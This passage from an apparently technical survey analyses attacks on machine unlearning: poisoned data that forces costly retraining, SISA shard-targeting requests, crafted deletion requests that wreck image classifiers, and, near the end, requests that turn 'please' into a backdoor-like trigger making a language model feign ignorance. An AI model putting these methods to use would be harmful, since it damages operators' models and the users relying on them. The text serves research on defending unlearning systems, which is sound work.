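The attack meets Crosby and Wallach's first condition, that the rule determining the amount of work is known. The formula for β and the threshold are public, and an attacker who knows the type of model can estimate how much influence an example will have. Certified removal adds secret random noise, b, to protect privacy, but Marchant and colleagues' attack worked without the attacker learning b.

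The second condition, that the attacker can supply or predict the input, holds in part. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples, but their influence also depends on everyone else's data. In the main tests the attacker could see all of that data and the trained weights, which is unrealistic for most outsiders. Marchant and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with an attacker who knew only the type of model and prepared the poisoned images using separate but similar data. This attacker did about as well as the fully informed one, with a retrain interval of 7.88 versus 8.15 on Binary-MNIST and 19.0 versus 18.5 on MNIST, so keeping the training data secret gave the operator almost no protection. But the substitute data came from the same collection of digits, and an attacker who had to guess at a company's private data might do worse.

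The hardest condition to meet is getting enough data into the training set. The attacker must contribute data before training, and the operator must include it, record who supplied it, and later accept the deletion requests. A service that trains on its users' uploads might meet all these requirements. An attacker could spread the examples over Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as belonging to separate people. But the nurse in the earlier example, who finds her address in a finished model, had no chance to shape the training data, and neither does anyone who decides to attack only after the model's release. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page can't be sure that a developer will collect it. The tests also assumed that the operator processes each request as it arrives rather than in batches.

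The direct evidence comes from very small models. The tests show how far an attacker can shift the timing of retraining, but a 16-second retraining is no burden, so the harm to a real operator is still a projection.

### Later work on convex models

Poisoned data can also make unlearning slow without triggering retraining. Some unlearning methods start from the old weights and take small steps until they reach the weights that minimize the loss on the remaining data. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that a single example can put those new weights arbitrarily far from the old ones. Unlearning the example can then take longer than retraining from scratch.

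The proof assumes the attacker can contribute an example of any size. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so each doubling of the time requires a vastly more extreme example. An operator who rejects impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white, would rule out the worst cases. In a simulated regression with 1,000 examples, Allouah and colleagues found that unlearning unusual data could take up to ten times as long as it did after training that limits the effect of outliers.

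More recent methods need little computation per request for most data. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, studied long series of deletions from convex models that have about as many weights as training examples. They proved that one to three Newton steps per deletion are enough, depending on how strict the guarantee is and whether the operator may keep an unpublished copy of the model. If the result fails an accuracy check after those steps, the program continues with a slower method until the result passes.

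This result holds with high probability when the data are drawn at random from the statistical model that Shang and colleagues assume, and it excludes a small class of extreme datasets. An attacker who contributes data can choose it deliberately, as the sender of colliding keys does. The slower fallback method is therefore a possible target, although how much computation it needs on poisoned data is unknown. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) avoids this kind of fallback by fixing the amount of computation per deletion, again for convex models.

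### Deep networks

Chatbots and modern image classifiers are deep networks, which pass data through many layers of weights. Their loss is not convex. It has many low points instead of one, so the argument that a Newton step lands near the right one no longer holds. Guo and colleagues could certify removal for only part of such a model. They froze a network already trained on public data and fitted a linear model to its output, so that deletion affected only the linear part. A company that adapts a public network to its users' data in this way might be open to the slow-down attack, but the attacker would have to find inputs that still have a large influence after passing through the frozen layers. Marchant and colleagues did not test this. They wrote in 2022 that certified unlearning for deep networks "remains elusive", and left attacks on it to future work.

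*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of several methods developed since. It modifies the Newton step and limits the size of the weights during training, which gives a bound on the error that is the same whatever data the operator deletes. The system adds enough noise after each update to cover the bound, and no running total can trigger a retraining. On three image classifiers, including a standard 18-layer network, the method was more than ten times as fast as retraining.

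A slow-down attack of the kind described above would not work here, because poisoned data cannot change the bound. But the bound depends on two constants that nobody can calculate for a real deep network. Zhang and colleagues treated them as adjustable settings, which they acknowledge makes the stated level of protection imprecise. Repeated requests also weaken the guarantee. In one version, ε becomes kε after k requests. If an operator had promised to keep ε below 10 and each request added 1, the operator would have to retrain after ten requests, whatever they contained. An attacker could therefore force retraining by sending many deletion requests for ordinary data.

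*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for those constants. Its method adds noise to the weights while training them further on the retain set, for a number of steps determined by the chosen settings. It then trains the model normally to recover the lost accuracy. To reach 50% accuracy on a set of small colour photographs, the method needed 23 or 24 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. The largest saving at any accuracy level was about half.

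Such a small saving leaves a slow-down attacker little to gain. Triggering a retraining is very damaging when it takes 1,000 times as much computation as an update, but here it takes at most twice as much, so an attacker who forced one at every request would at most double the operator's computation. However, each ordinary update then takes at least half as much computation as a retraining, so flooding the operator with deletion requests becomes the more serious threat. The tests also used tiny networks, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, except for one test that retrained only the last few layers of a larger network. Koloskova and colleagues warn that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows.

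As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a slow-down attack on certified unlearning of a deep network, perhaps because there are few systems to attack. Ren and colleagues still describe non-convexity as a key barrier to certified unlearning, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, judge that existing unlearning methods are not yet ready for large-scale use. They also point out that researchers often test these methods by deleting examples at random. Koloskova and colleagues, for example, deleted a random tenth of the data. These tests measure how much computation a deletion usually takes, but an attacker would look for deletions that take more.

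## Deletion requests and models trained in separate parts

Certified removal relies on a mathematical shortcut that works best for simple models. Retraining works for any model, and an operator can reduce the computation it requires by arranging the training data in advance so that each deletion affects only part of the system. The best-known way to do this is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The 2024 survey mentioned earlier has the same title.

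### Shards, slices and checkpoints

Suppose a company wants to train an image classifier on 50,000 photographs. Under SISA, it divides them at random into ten shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models share no information during training. To classify a new picture, the system runs all ten and takes a majority vote.

If someone asks the company to delete a photograph, the company finds the shard that contains it and retrains that shard's model without it. The other nine models never saw the photograph, so they can stay as they are. The unlearning is exact, and the company has retrained on a tenth of the data. (The guarantee assumes that people choose their requests without watching how the system responds, since adaptive requests can break it, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains.)

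The company can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into, say, ten slices. It trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It then continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and so on until the model has trained on all ten. To delete a photograph in slice 4, the company goes back to the checkpoint saved after slice 3 and repeats the training from there without the photograph.

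Every deletion in SISA leads to some retraining, so there is no quick update for an attacker to defeat. The amount of retraining depends on where the deleted item sits in the training data, not on how strongly it influenced the model. The poisoned images that worked against certified removal would therefore gain an attacker nothing here.

### Why early slices cost more

Let R be the number of slices in a shard. Step i trains on the first i slices, so if every step makes the same number of passes through its data, the work in step i is proportional to i. Deleting an item in slice r means repeating steps r to R. As a share of the shard's whole training, this is

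[r + (r + 1) + … + R] / [1 + 2 + … + R] = 1 − r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1)).

With ten slices, deleting an item from slice 1 means repeating all of the shard's training, deleting one from slice 5 means repeating 82% of it, and deleting one from slice 10 means repeating 18%.

If an item is equally likely to be in any slice, the average of r(r − 1) is (R² − 1)/3, and the average share comes to

2/3 + 1/(3R),

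as Bourtoule and colleagues also found. The worst case is 1, so the ratio of the worst cost to the average is

1 / (2/3 + 1/(3R)) = 3R/(2R + 1).

For ten slices this ratio is 30/21, or about 1.43, and it never exceeds 1.5 for any number of slices. An attacker whose items all lay in first slices could therefore increase the computation per request by at most half, whereas the slow-down attack on certified removal increased it about 13-fold.

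Under SISA, a hostile deletion request costs the operator little more than an ordinary one, but the ordinary one is already expensive. In the earlier invented example, the model costs $50,000 to retrain and a request costs its sender $5. With ten shards of ten slices, an average deletion costs the operator $3,500 in retraining and $20 in review, or about 700 times what the sender spends. That is far less than the multiple of about 10,000 for retraining the whole model, but an attacker can impose it without any special preparation.

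### How many shards a group of requests reaches

If the operator handles deletion requests one at a time, each one requires retraining one shard's model, so ten requests in ten different shards take about as much work as ten in the same shard. The choice of shard matters only when the operator handles requests in batches, because requests in the same shard can then share one retraining.

Let S be the number of shards and B the number of deletions in the group, each equally likely to fall in any shard. One deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. All B miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^B. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

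S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^B).

The table gives the results for ten shards. Its last column also accounts for slices, assuming ten per shard. The operator must repeat step i in a shard if any of the B items is in that shard's first i slices, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − i/100)^B.

| Random deletions handled together | Expected shards reached | Expected share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 7% |
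| 5 | 4.1 | 30% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 23 | 9.1 | 77% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 84% |

Tavory and colleagues point out that deletions reach nearly all S shards once the number of deletions, B, passes roughly S log S, which is about 23 for ten shards.

An attacker who knows which shard and slice each item is in can force the operator to retrain everything from the beginning with ten requests, each for an item in the first slice of a different shard. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) calls this SISA's key weakness. Ten random requests would cause about half as much retraining.

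### Why hiding the assignment gains little

Someone who doesn't know the assignment can simply send more requests. Once the requests have reached k of the ten shards, the next one reaches a new shard with probability (10 − k)/10, so it takes 10/(10 − k) more requests on average to do so. Adding these up for k = 0 to 9 gives

10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29.3.

Secrecy therefore raises the number of requests needed to reach all ten shards from ten to about 29. At $5 per request, the attacker pays about $146 instead of $50 to make an operator retrain all ten models. This ratio grows slowly with the number of shards. With 100 shards, an uninformed attacker needs about 519 requests, about five times the 100 that an informed one needs.

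Even this may overstate the benefit of keeping shard assignments secret. Attackers who can delete only their own data must first have an item in every shard. If the operator assigns items at random, that takes about 29 contributions on average, whether or not the attacker later learns where they went. Secrecy saves the operator some deletion requests but doesn't increase the number of contributions the attacker needs.

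Hash tables are different because they slow down only when many keys pile up in one bucket, which almost never happens by chance. A secret hash function keeps an attacker from choosing keys that collide, so the table stays fast. Deletion from a sharded model is slow when the requests are spread across many shards, and even random requests are spread out that way.

### Measured savings

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as retraining the whole model for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The savings from sharding had disappeared by about three requests per shard, or 60 in all. This fits the formula, by which 60 random deletions would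 reach about 19 of the 20 shards.

They considered this limit acceptable because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggested that people ask to delete only about one item in a million. The house-number set has about 605,000 images, so at that rate the operator would expect fewer than one request. But the estimate is for people who want their data removed, not attackers. An attacker who had contributed 60 of the images, about 0.01% of the set, could single-handedly eliminate the saving by requesting their deletion.

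Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, tested much larger deletions. They randomly removed 5% to 30% of the training images from three datasets, using SISA with three shards. When every shard needed an update, unlearning took nearly as long as full retraining. SISA's accuracy also fell steadily as they deleted more images, while a single model retrained on the same remaining images lost almost no accuracy.

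More shards would make each retraining smaller, but the loss of accuracy limits how many an operator can use, because each model learns only from its own shard. Above 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than five percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, the share of pictures whose right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by about 16 points from 92.87%. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the loss to about 12 points.

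Starting from a model already trained on public images helped more. With this approach and ten shards, accuracy on a 100-category task fell by about four percentage points for the top guess and by less than one for the top five. Every model would still have been trained on the public images, so this works only if nobody needs to delete them.

### Grouping data that people are likely to delete

Random sharding spreads the records likely to be deleted over every shard. An operator who can predict which records these are could group them, so that most requests reach the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in one country were ten times as likely to request deletion as people in the largest. Their program filled each shard until it reached a fixed number of expected requests. It produced 19 shards and reduced expected retraining,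 but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

The method relies on an accurate forecast of deletion requests. Because each shard has the same number of expected requests, a shard from the country with few requests has to hold about ten times as much data as one from the country with many, or roughly 11% of all the data compared with 1% on the simulation's figures. An attacker with an account in the country with few requests could therefore cause ten times as much retraining per request as a typical user in the other country. With 19 equal shards, the same request would have required retraining on about 5% of the data.

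S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, extend this idea with a method that estimates how much each training example influences the model's predictions, groups similar examples, and tends to put high-influence examples from the same group into the same shard. A request to delete a whole category, such as every picture of a cat, should then affect fewer shards.

When a deletion request requires the operator to retrain a shard's model, IDSISA trains the new model on the shard's own data and also to imitate the averaged predictions of the models that the request didn't affect. This technique, called distillation, recovers some of the accuracy that SISA loses by training its models separately. After 5,000 cat pictures were deleted from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy on the other categories was 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary SISA.

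The savings in work varied. Unlearning the cat pictures took 81 minutes with IDSISA, compared with 87 with SISA. Unlearning 500 pictures scattered over all the categories affected eight of the ten shards instead of all ten, and took 62 minutes instead of 87. On a set of clothing pictures, IDSISA was slightly slower than SISA.

### When one retraining causes another

When models teach each other, one deletion can force the operator to retrain several of them, which doesn't happen in ordinary SISA. Suppose the model for shard 2 helps to teach the model for shard 5, and a user later deletes a picture from shard 2. The operator must retrain both models, because the model for shard 5 learned from predictions that the deleted picture had influenced. If the model for shard 5 has since taught the model for shard 7, the operator must retrain that one as well.

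IDSISA records which shards have taught which. For each deletion request, a program starts from the shards that contain the deleted data and uses the record to find every shard they have taught, directly or through others. The operator retrains all of these shards, using only unaffected shards as teachers. S K and colleagues prove that no model depends on the deleted data after this retraining. The proof does not rule out having to retrain every shard.

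To measure the cost, they ran eight requests in a row on CIFAR-10 with ten shards, each deleting data from one category.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shards containing deleted data | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Shards retrained | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Five of the eight requests required the operator to retrain extra shards, which raised the total from 48 shard retrainings to 61. Two of the five required retraining all ten shards. That left no unaffected shards to act as teachers, so it cleared the record of dependencies, and the next request in each case (the fourth and the seventh) required no extra retraining.

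A milder sequence, which alternated deletions from one category with scattered deletions, caused no extra retraining over ten requests. This result offers limited reassurance because the scattered requests already reached nearly every shard, leaving few dependencies to carry over from one request to the next.

S K and colleagues designed the sequence of eight requests to stress the method, but they didn't search for the most damaging order. An attacker who did might force a retraining of all ten shards more often. The attacker would need to know or guess which shards had taught which, and have the right to delete data from the teaching shards. Even then, a single request could force at most a retraining of all ten shards, which is also the maximum under ordinary SISA.

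The operator could clear the dependencies by retraining every shard at regular intervals. On CIFAR-10, doing so after every five requests would add about 12 minutes per request, while IDSISA saves only about 5.5 minutes per request over SISA. The operator would have to wait for at least 11 requests between retrainings for IDSISA to still save time, and dependencies would build up in the meantime.

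Grouping and teaching reduce the typical amount of retraining but not the maximum, so an operator who plans for the average could still have to retrain the whole model after a single request. Lowering the maximum takes a different approach, such as Tavory and colleagues' design, which avoids most retraining by subtracting most deleted examples from stored totals.

Another approach does more training in advance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues start from a pretrained model and add small sets of new weights, training different layers on different slices of the data. To delete an item, the operator switches off the layers that its slice affected, with no immediate retraining. A deletion from the first slice would still disable all the added weights, so the researchers train several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices and four suitable orders, each slice comes first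 in only one copy, so an attacker must target all four slices to disable a shard. Disabling ten shards then takes 40 well-aimed requests instead of ten. The operator must train the extra copies before any request arrives, and the system becomes less accurate as the operator switches off more layers.

### Large language models

Developers rarely consider SISA practical for large language models, partly because each model would learn from only a fraction of the text. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet suggests that this reduces performance most on difficult tasks, and answering arbitrary questions fluently and accurately is far harder than naming the object in a photograph. If SISA used ten models, each as large as the original, every answer would also take about ten times the computation, even if nobody ever requested a deletion.

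Retraining would remain expensive too. If a model cost $50 million to train, retraining one of ten equal shards would cost about $5 million. A single request may also involve documents in several shards. If the nurse's address appears on ten web pages and the developer has assigned those pages to shards at random, her request affects 6.5 of the ten shards on average. Putting all the pages about one person in the same shard would help, but the developer would have to find them before training, and finding them is already one of the hardest parts of handling a request.

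Research on training models in separate parts has mostly avoided these difficulties by using smaller models or focusing on later stages of training. S K and colleagues didn't test transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did, with models of up to 13 billion weights, but they assumed that people would ask to delete only the private data used to adapt the model, not the much larger body of text used to build it.

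*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a sharded language model, with up to 37 billion weights. It starts with a model trained on public web text. The owner of each further dataset, such as a news archive or a collection of computer code, trains an extra module on that dataset alone, next to a frozen copy of the public model. Because the modules all learn to work with the same frozen model, the developer can combine them without training them together. A router then selects which modules process each piece of text. Adding the modules improved average results on 31 tests by 41% over the public model alone.

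To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its module and the matching entry in the router. This takes almost no computation, so an attacker can't force retraining by asking to withdraw whole datasets. Removing one person's data from within a dataset is harder. The developer must either retrain that module or switch it off and lose everything else it learned. The public model can't be switched off this way, and every module depends on it. If the nurse's address came from an ordinary web page, it would probably be in the public model.

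## Deletion requests that damage the corrected model

Retraining part of a sharded system takes a lot of computation but produces a sound model. Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set, may take only seconds per update, but it can leave the model worse at tasks unrelated to the request. An attacker who can cause this damage burdens the operator without slowing the update.

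### How forgetting spills over

The loss measures how badly a model predicts some data. Its gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. Gradient ascent moves them along it:

θ ← θ + η g_F.

Here θ is the list of weights, g_F is the gradient on the forget set, and η sets the size of the step. The loss on the forget set goes up, as intended. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, work out what happens to any other data D, whose gradient is g_D. To a first approximation, the loss on D changes by

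η (g_F · g_D),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the forget set and D depend on different weights, the sum is zero and D is unharmed. In a toy model with two weights, let g_F = (3, 1) and g_D = (2, −1). The sum is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the loss on D by 0.05. In a language model, the weights that produce the nurse's address also help to produce street names, grammar and other people's addresses. The formula describes one small step, so it is better at predicting which data will suffer than how much they will suffer after many steps.

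Spillover is worse when a deletion request targets something the model never learned. If the model gives the next word of a text probability p, the loss on that word is −log p, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a memorised word with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for an unfamiliar word with p = 0.1. Gradient ascent therefore pushes 90 times harder on the unfamiliar word's score.

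Kim and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They taught a model facts about the authors and then used gradient ascent to remove some facts about 20 of them. After 60 steps, the average probability of correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the deletion request also included an equal number of facts the model had never seen, the average fell to 0.412.

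The nurse can't see what a model holds about her, so she might reasonably list every address she has ever had. These requests were not malicious, but an attacker could make the same kind of request on purpose, with almost no preparation.

### What the damage costs

The operator of a damaged model has to pay to detect the problem, restore an earlier version, redo the valid corrections made since then, and test the result. In a hypothetical example, an operator saves the weights after every deletion but runs its full test, which costs $500, only after every 40th. If the test fails, the operator can test the copy saved halfway through those 40 deletions, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. Finding the harmful request this way takes at most six more tests, or $3,000.

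Suppose it was request 11. The operator restores the copy saved after request 10, repeats the 29 later deletions at $20 each, and tests again. The total is

$3,000 + $580 + $500 = $4,080.

If the request cost its sender $5, the cost ratio is 816, without counting harm to users.

The search works only if one request caused the damage. If 40 valid requests each caused a little of it, the operator has no single request to reject. Restoring the old weights would also undo all 40 deletions.

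### Requests that remove too much

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, use "over-unlearning" to mean removing more information than a request should cover. They consider a company that offers a model through a cloud service. The service does not hold the training data, so users upload the data they want unlearned, and the service cannot check these uploads against the originals.

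An attacker can exploit this by uploading altered data. One of Hu and colleagues' strategies blends in material from a different task, so that unlearning the data makes the model worse at that task too. Another alters an image until it lies close to the boundary between two of the model's categories. Such an image carries more information about the boundary's location, so unlearning it changes the model more. Both strategies require only the access to predictions that any customer has.

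In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how severe this kind of damage can be. The usual definition of unlearning assumes that the forget set (the data to be deleted) is part of the training data. Their attacker instead requests the deletion of images that closely resemble training images but were never in the training set.

The attacker starts with 10 to 100 genuine training images, X, and looks for small changes that maximise

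L_R(U(θ, X)).

U(θ, X) stands for the model's weights after it unlearns X, and L_R is the loss on the retain set. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate how each pixel in X affects the retain-set loss after unlearning. An attacker with query access sees only the loss and has to estimate the effect by trying random changes.

A simple linear model helps explain why small changes can be enough. Suppose training adds up n examples to get the weights, h = Σ yx, where x is a list of features with length about 1 and the label y is 1 or −1. Unlearning subtracts the deleted examples from this sum. The attacker shifts each of m deleted examples by a small distance ε in the direction that makes the subtraction remove more of h, so together the shifts remove an extra mε. If each example has far more features than there are examples, the length of h is about √n, so the model's predictions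 reverse once mε exceeds √n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, this takes just over 200 examples, or 2% of the data. Huang and colleagues proved that in such a setting, this kind of attack can make the model misclassify the entire retain set.

### Measured damage to image classifiers

Huang and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on test images, in percentage points, compared with unlearning the same number of unaltered images.

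| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, query access | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 36 | 35 | 62 |
| 20 | 82 | 25 | 69 | 54 |
| 50 | 81 | 14 | 86 | 50 |
| 100 | 81 | 10 | 88 | 24 |

In the worst cases with full access, accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%. Unlearning unaltered images left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 87% or 88%.

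When the attacker can only query the model, the paper's summary gives worst-case accuracies of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure conflicts with the paper's detailed results, in which the largest drop was 38 points, to about 50%.

Query access is also a strong assumption, because to compare two versions of a request, the attacker must know the model's loss after unlearning each one. A search of 1,000 steps therefore needs at least 2,000 trial runs of the unlearning procedure, which no sensible operator would allow. More realistically, an outsider would prepare the images on a substitute model. When Huang and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, requests of ten images cut accuracy on the retain set by 48 percentage points on average, but requests of 100 cut it by less than four.

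Knowing the exact unlearning method mattered less. Images prepared for one of three versions of gradient ascent worked almost as well against the other two. Two of the three versions include a term meant to protect the retain set, but it gave almost no protection.

Preparing a request with full access took about 72 seconds on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and up to 1,758 seconds for ImageNet. At an assumed $2 an hour, the longest run would cost about $1. But Huang and colleagues reported the best result from dozens of settings, so an attacker might spend tens of dollars.

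An attack that does less damage may cost the operator more because it is harder to notice. A model that gets nearly every picture wrong fails even a brief test, and an operator with a saved copy can discard the update within minutes. Huang and colleagues also attacked single CIFAR-10 categories, greatly reducing accuracy on the targeted category while keeping the fall in accuracy on the others below 10%. If a model had 1,000 equally common categories, a complete failure on one of them would lower its average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the operator might learn of the damage only from users.

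### Six checks on deletion requests

An operator could try to reject deletion requests for images that were not in the training set. It can't require an exact match, because people may hold slightly different copies of their own pictures. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG, for instance, changes many of its pixels. Huang and colleagues therefore tested six checks that reject a submitted image if its distance from the stored data exceeds a threshold.

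Four of the checks used image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet), which are short codes designed to stay similar when a picture changes slightly. A fifth, LPIPS, used a neural network to compare images in a way that roughly follows human judgement. These five let the operator store codes or summaries instead of the pictures. The sixth compared the pixels directly, which requires keeping all the training images.

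The researchers scored each check by the probability that it rated a random malicious image as further from the stored data than a random JPEG copy of a valid image. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker could change the images freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker limited the size of the changes, which weakened the attack slightly, many scores fell well below 0.5. The malicious images were then closer to the stored data than the honest copies, so any threshold loose enough to accept the copies would also accept the malicious images. LPIPS did very well against unrestricted changes but worst of all against restricted ones.

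The operator could instead find the closest stored image and unlearn that, which would keep altered images out, but unlearning some sets of genuine images also damages the model. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten training images and unlearned each with gradient ascent. The worst draw raised the error rate on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal draw. An attacker who owned enough images could search for such a combination, and an honest user could occasionally submit one by chance.

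### Ordinary requests to language models

Language models can break down under a series of deletion requests even if nobody intends harm. *ICCU* (2026) defines stability under such requests as meeting three conditions. The order of the requests should not affect the final behaviour, a new deletion should not undo an old one, and general ability should not gradually decline. The last condition is hard to meet because small losses compound. If each request removed 3% of the model's remaining ability, 20 requests would remove 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

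*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening to Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. A single round of gradient ascent did little harm, but when the same method handled requests one at a time, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell rapidly within 25 requests. At $5 each, those requests would cost their senders $125. If all were valid, the operator could not prevent the damage by refusing them.

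Newer methods can also deteriorate. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four successive deletions from a model trained on news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth. Adding a term that separates the forget set from other data in the model's internal representations reduced the drop to 3.0%. With that term at 0.3 of its strength, the model did about as well as before for two requests and collapsed at the third, so an operator who tested only the first two would have had little warning.

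The decline occurs partly because many deletion requests share phrases, such as "lives at" or "was born in", and each update lowers the probability of those words again. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls the result "cascading degradation" and proves that, under its assumptions, an earlier deletion makes a later, related one change the weights more. An attacker might exploit this by sending many similar requests, but the experiments used ordinary requests.

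Repeated deletions do not always degrade a model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80. After each round, the model's answers about the deleted authors stayed close to those of a retrained model, and it still performed reasonably well on the rest. However, five rounds is a short test for a service that might receive deletion requests every day.

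### Three steps to stabilise a series of deletions

FIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, adds three steps to ordinary unlearning.

1. It filters out repetition. The program splits each request into chunks and compares them with past requests. A chunk that closely resembles an old one gets a second test, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but concern different people. The program measures the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk. If the difference is large, it keeps the chunk in the request.
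2. It chooses an unlearning method for each request. The program measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the numbers that represent the request's text. Low sensitivity leads to an aggressive method, such as training on random labels. High sensitivity leads to negative preference optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.
3. It limits the update to part of the model. The program switches off each layer in turn and records how much the loss on the request changes. It then updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest changes, which is eight of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B.

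To test FIT, Xu and colleagues generated 600 short texts containing personal information, copyrighted material or harmful content, and trained models on them. They then sent up to 300 deletion requests, whereas they say earlier tests typically used fewer than ten.

They scored each model against a reference model that had never seen the forget set. For each model, they combined three measures of its answers on the retain set (probability, overlap with the correct wording and accuracy) by multiplying them and taking the cube root. Call the result R for the corrected model and R* for the reference. The retain score is

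max(0, 1 − |R/R* − 1|),

so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows this score for two models, together with the percentage of school mathematics problems the model solved after the last request. The reference models solved 58.8% (Llama-3-8B) and 84.8% (Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights).

| Model and method | Retain score after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | Mathematics after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
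| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, preference optimisation with penalty | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, preference optimisation with penalty | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, FIT | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 74.3% |

The larger model lasted longer under gradient ascent but still collapsed by 180 requests. FIT kept both models usable, although Qwen3-14B lost about ten points in mathematics. Choosing a method for each request contributed most to FIT's performance. After 300 requests, Llama-3-8B's retain score was 0.71 with the full method, 0.63 without filtering, 0.48 without the limit on layers, and 0.07 without choosing a method for each request.

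Xu and colleagues list deliberate floods of requests among the threats to such systems, but they tested only ordinary requests. Each of FIT's steps depends on the content of the request, so, as with certified removal, a sender who understood the measurements might influence how the operator processes it. For instance, the sender might word the request so that the program chooses an aggressive method.

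### Repeated weight edits

Targeted edits can cause general damage even though they change few weights. PISCES, the one editing method in Xu and colleagues' comparison, did as badly as gradient ascent. Its retain score was 0.00 on both models at 60 requests and every later stage. On a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B ended at 25.6%, barely above guessing, compared with 66.0% for the reference model. Qwen3-14B fell from 80.0% to 54.7%.

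Repeated edits can therefore cause the same kind of collapse, but the evidence comes from one editing method, tested by researchers who were proposing a competing method. Other ways of editing weights may be more stable. The first reported measurement came at 60 requests, so the results don't show whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

### Crafted requests to language models

Attackers can do more precise damage by exploiting how language models unlearn. A survey of unlearning by Ren and colleagues reports evidence that, after gradient ascent, a model still recognises the material in the forget set but has learned to respond as if it did not know it. Suppose a model has unlearned a book called *Watermelon on the Moon*. If someone asks who wrote it and, in the same prompt, where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may answer neither question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random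 Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor, with words from the forget set as the trigger.

The attack in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) turns common words into such triggers. The attacker rewrites about a third of the questions in a deletion request to include "please", which adds only about 2% to the text and looks natural. Gradient ascent does not distinguish the book's title from the polite phrase around it, so the model learns to act ignorant when either appears. It then fails to answer ordinary users who say "please".

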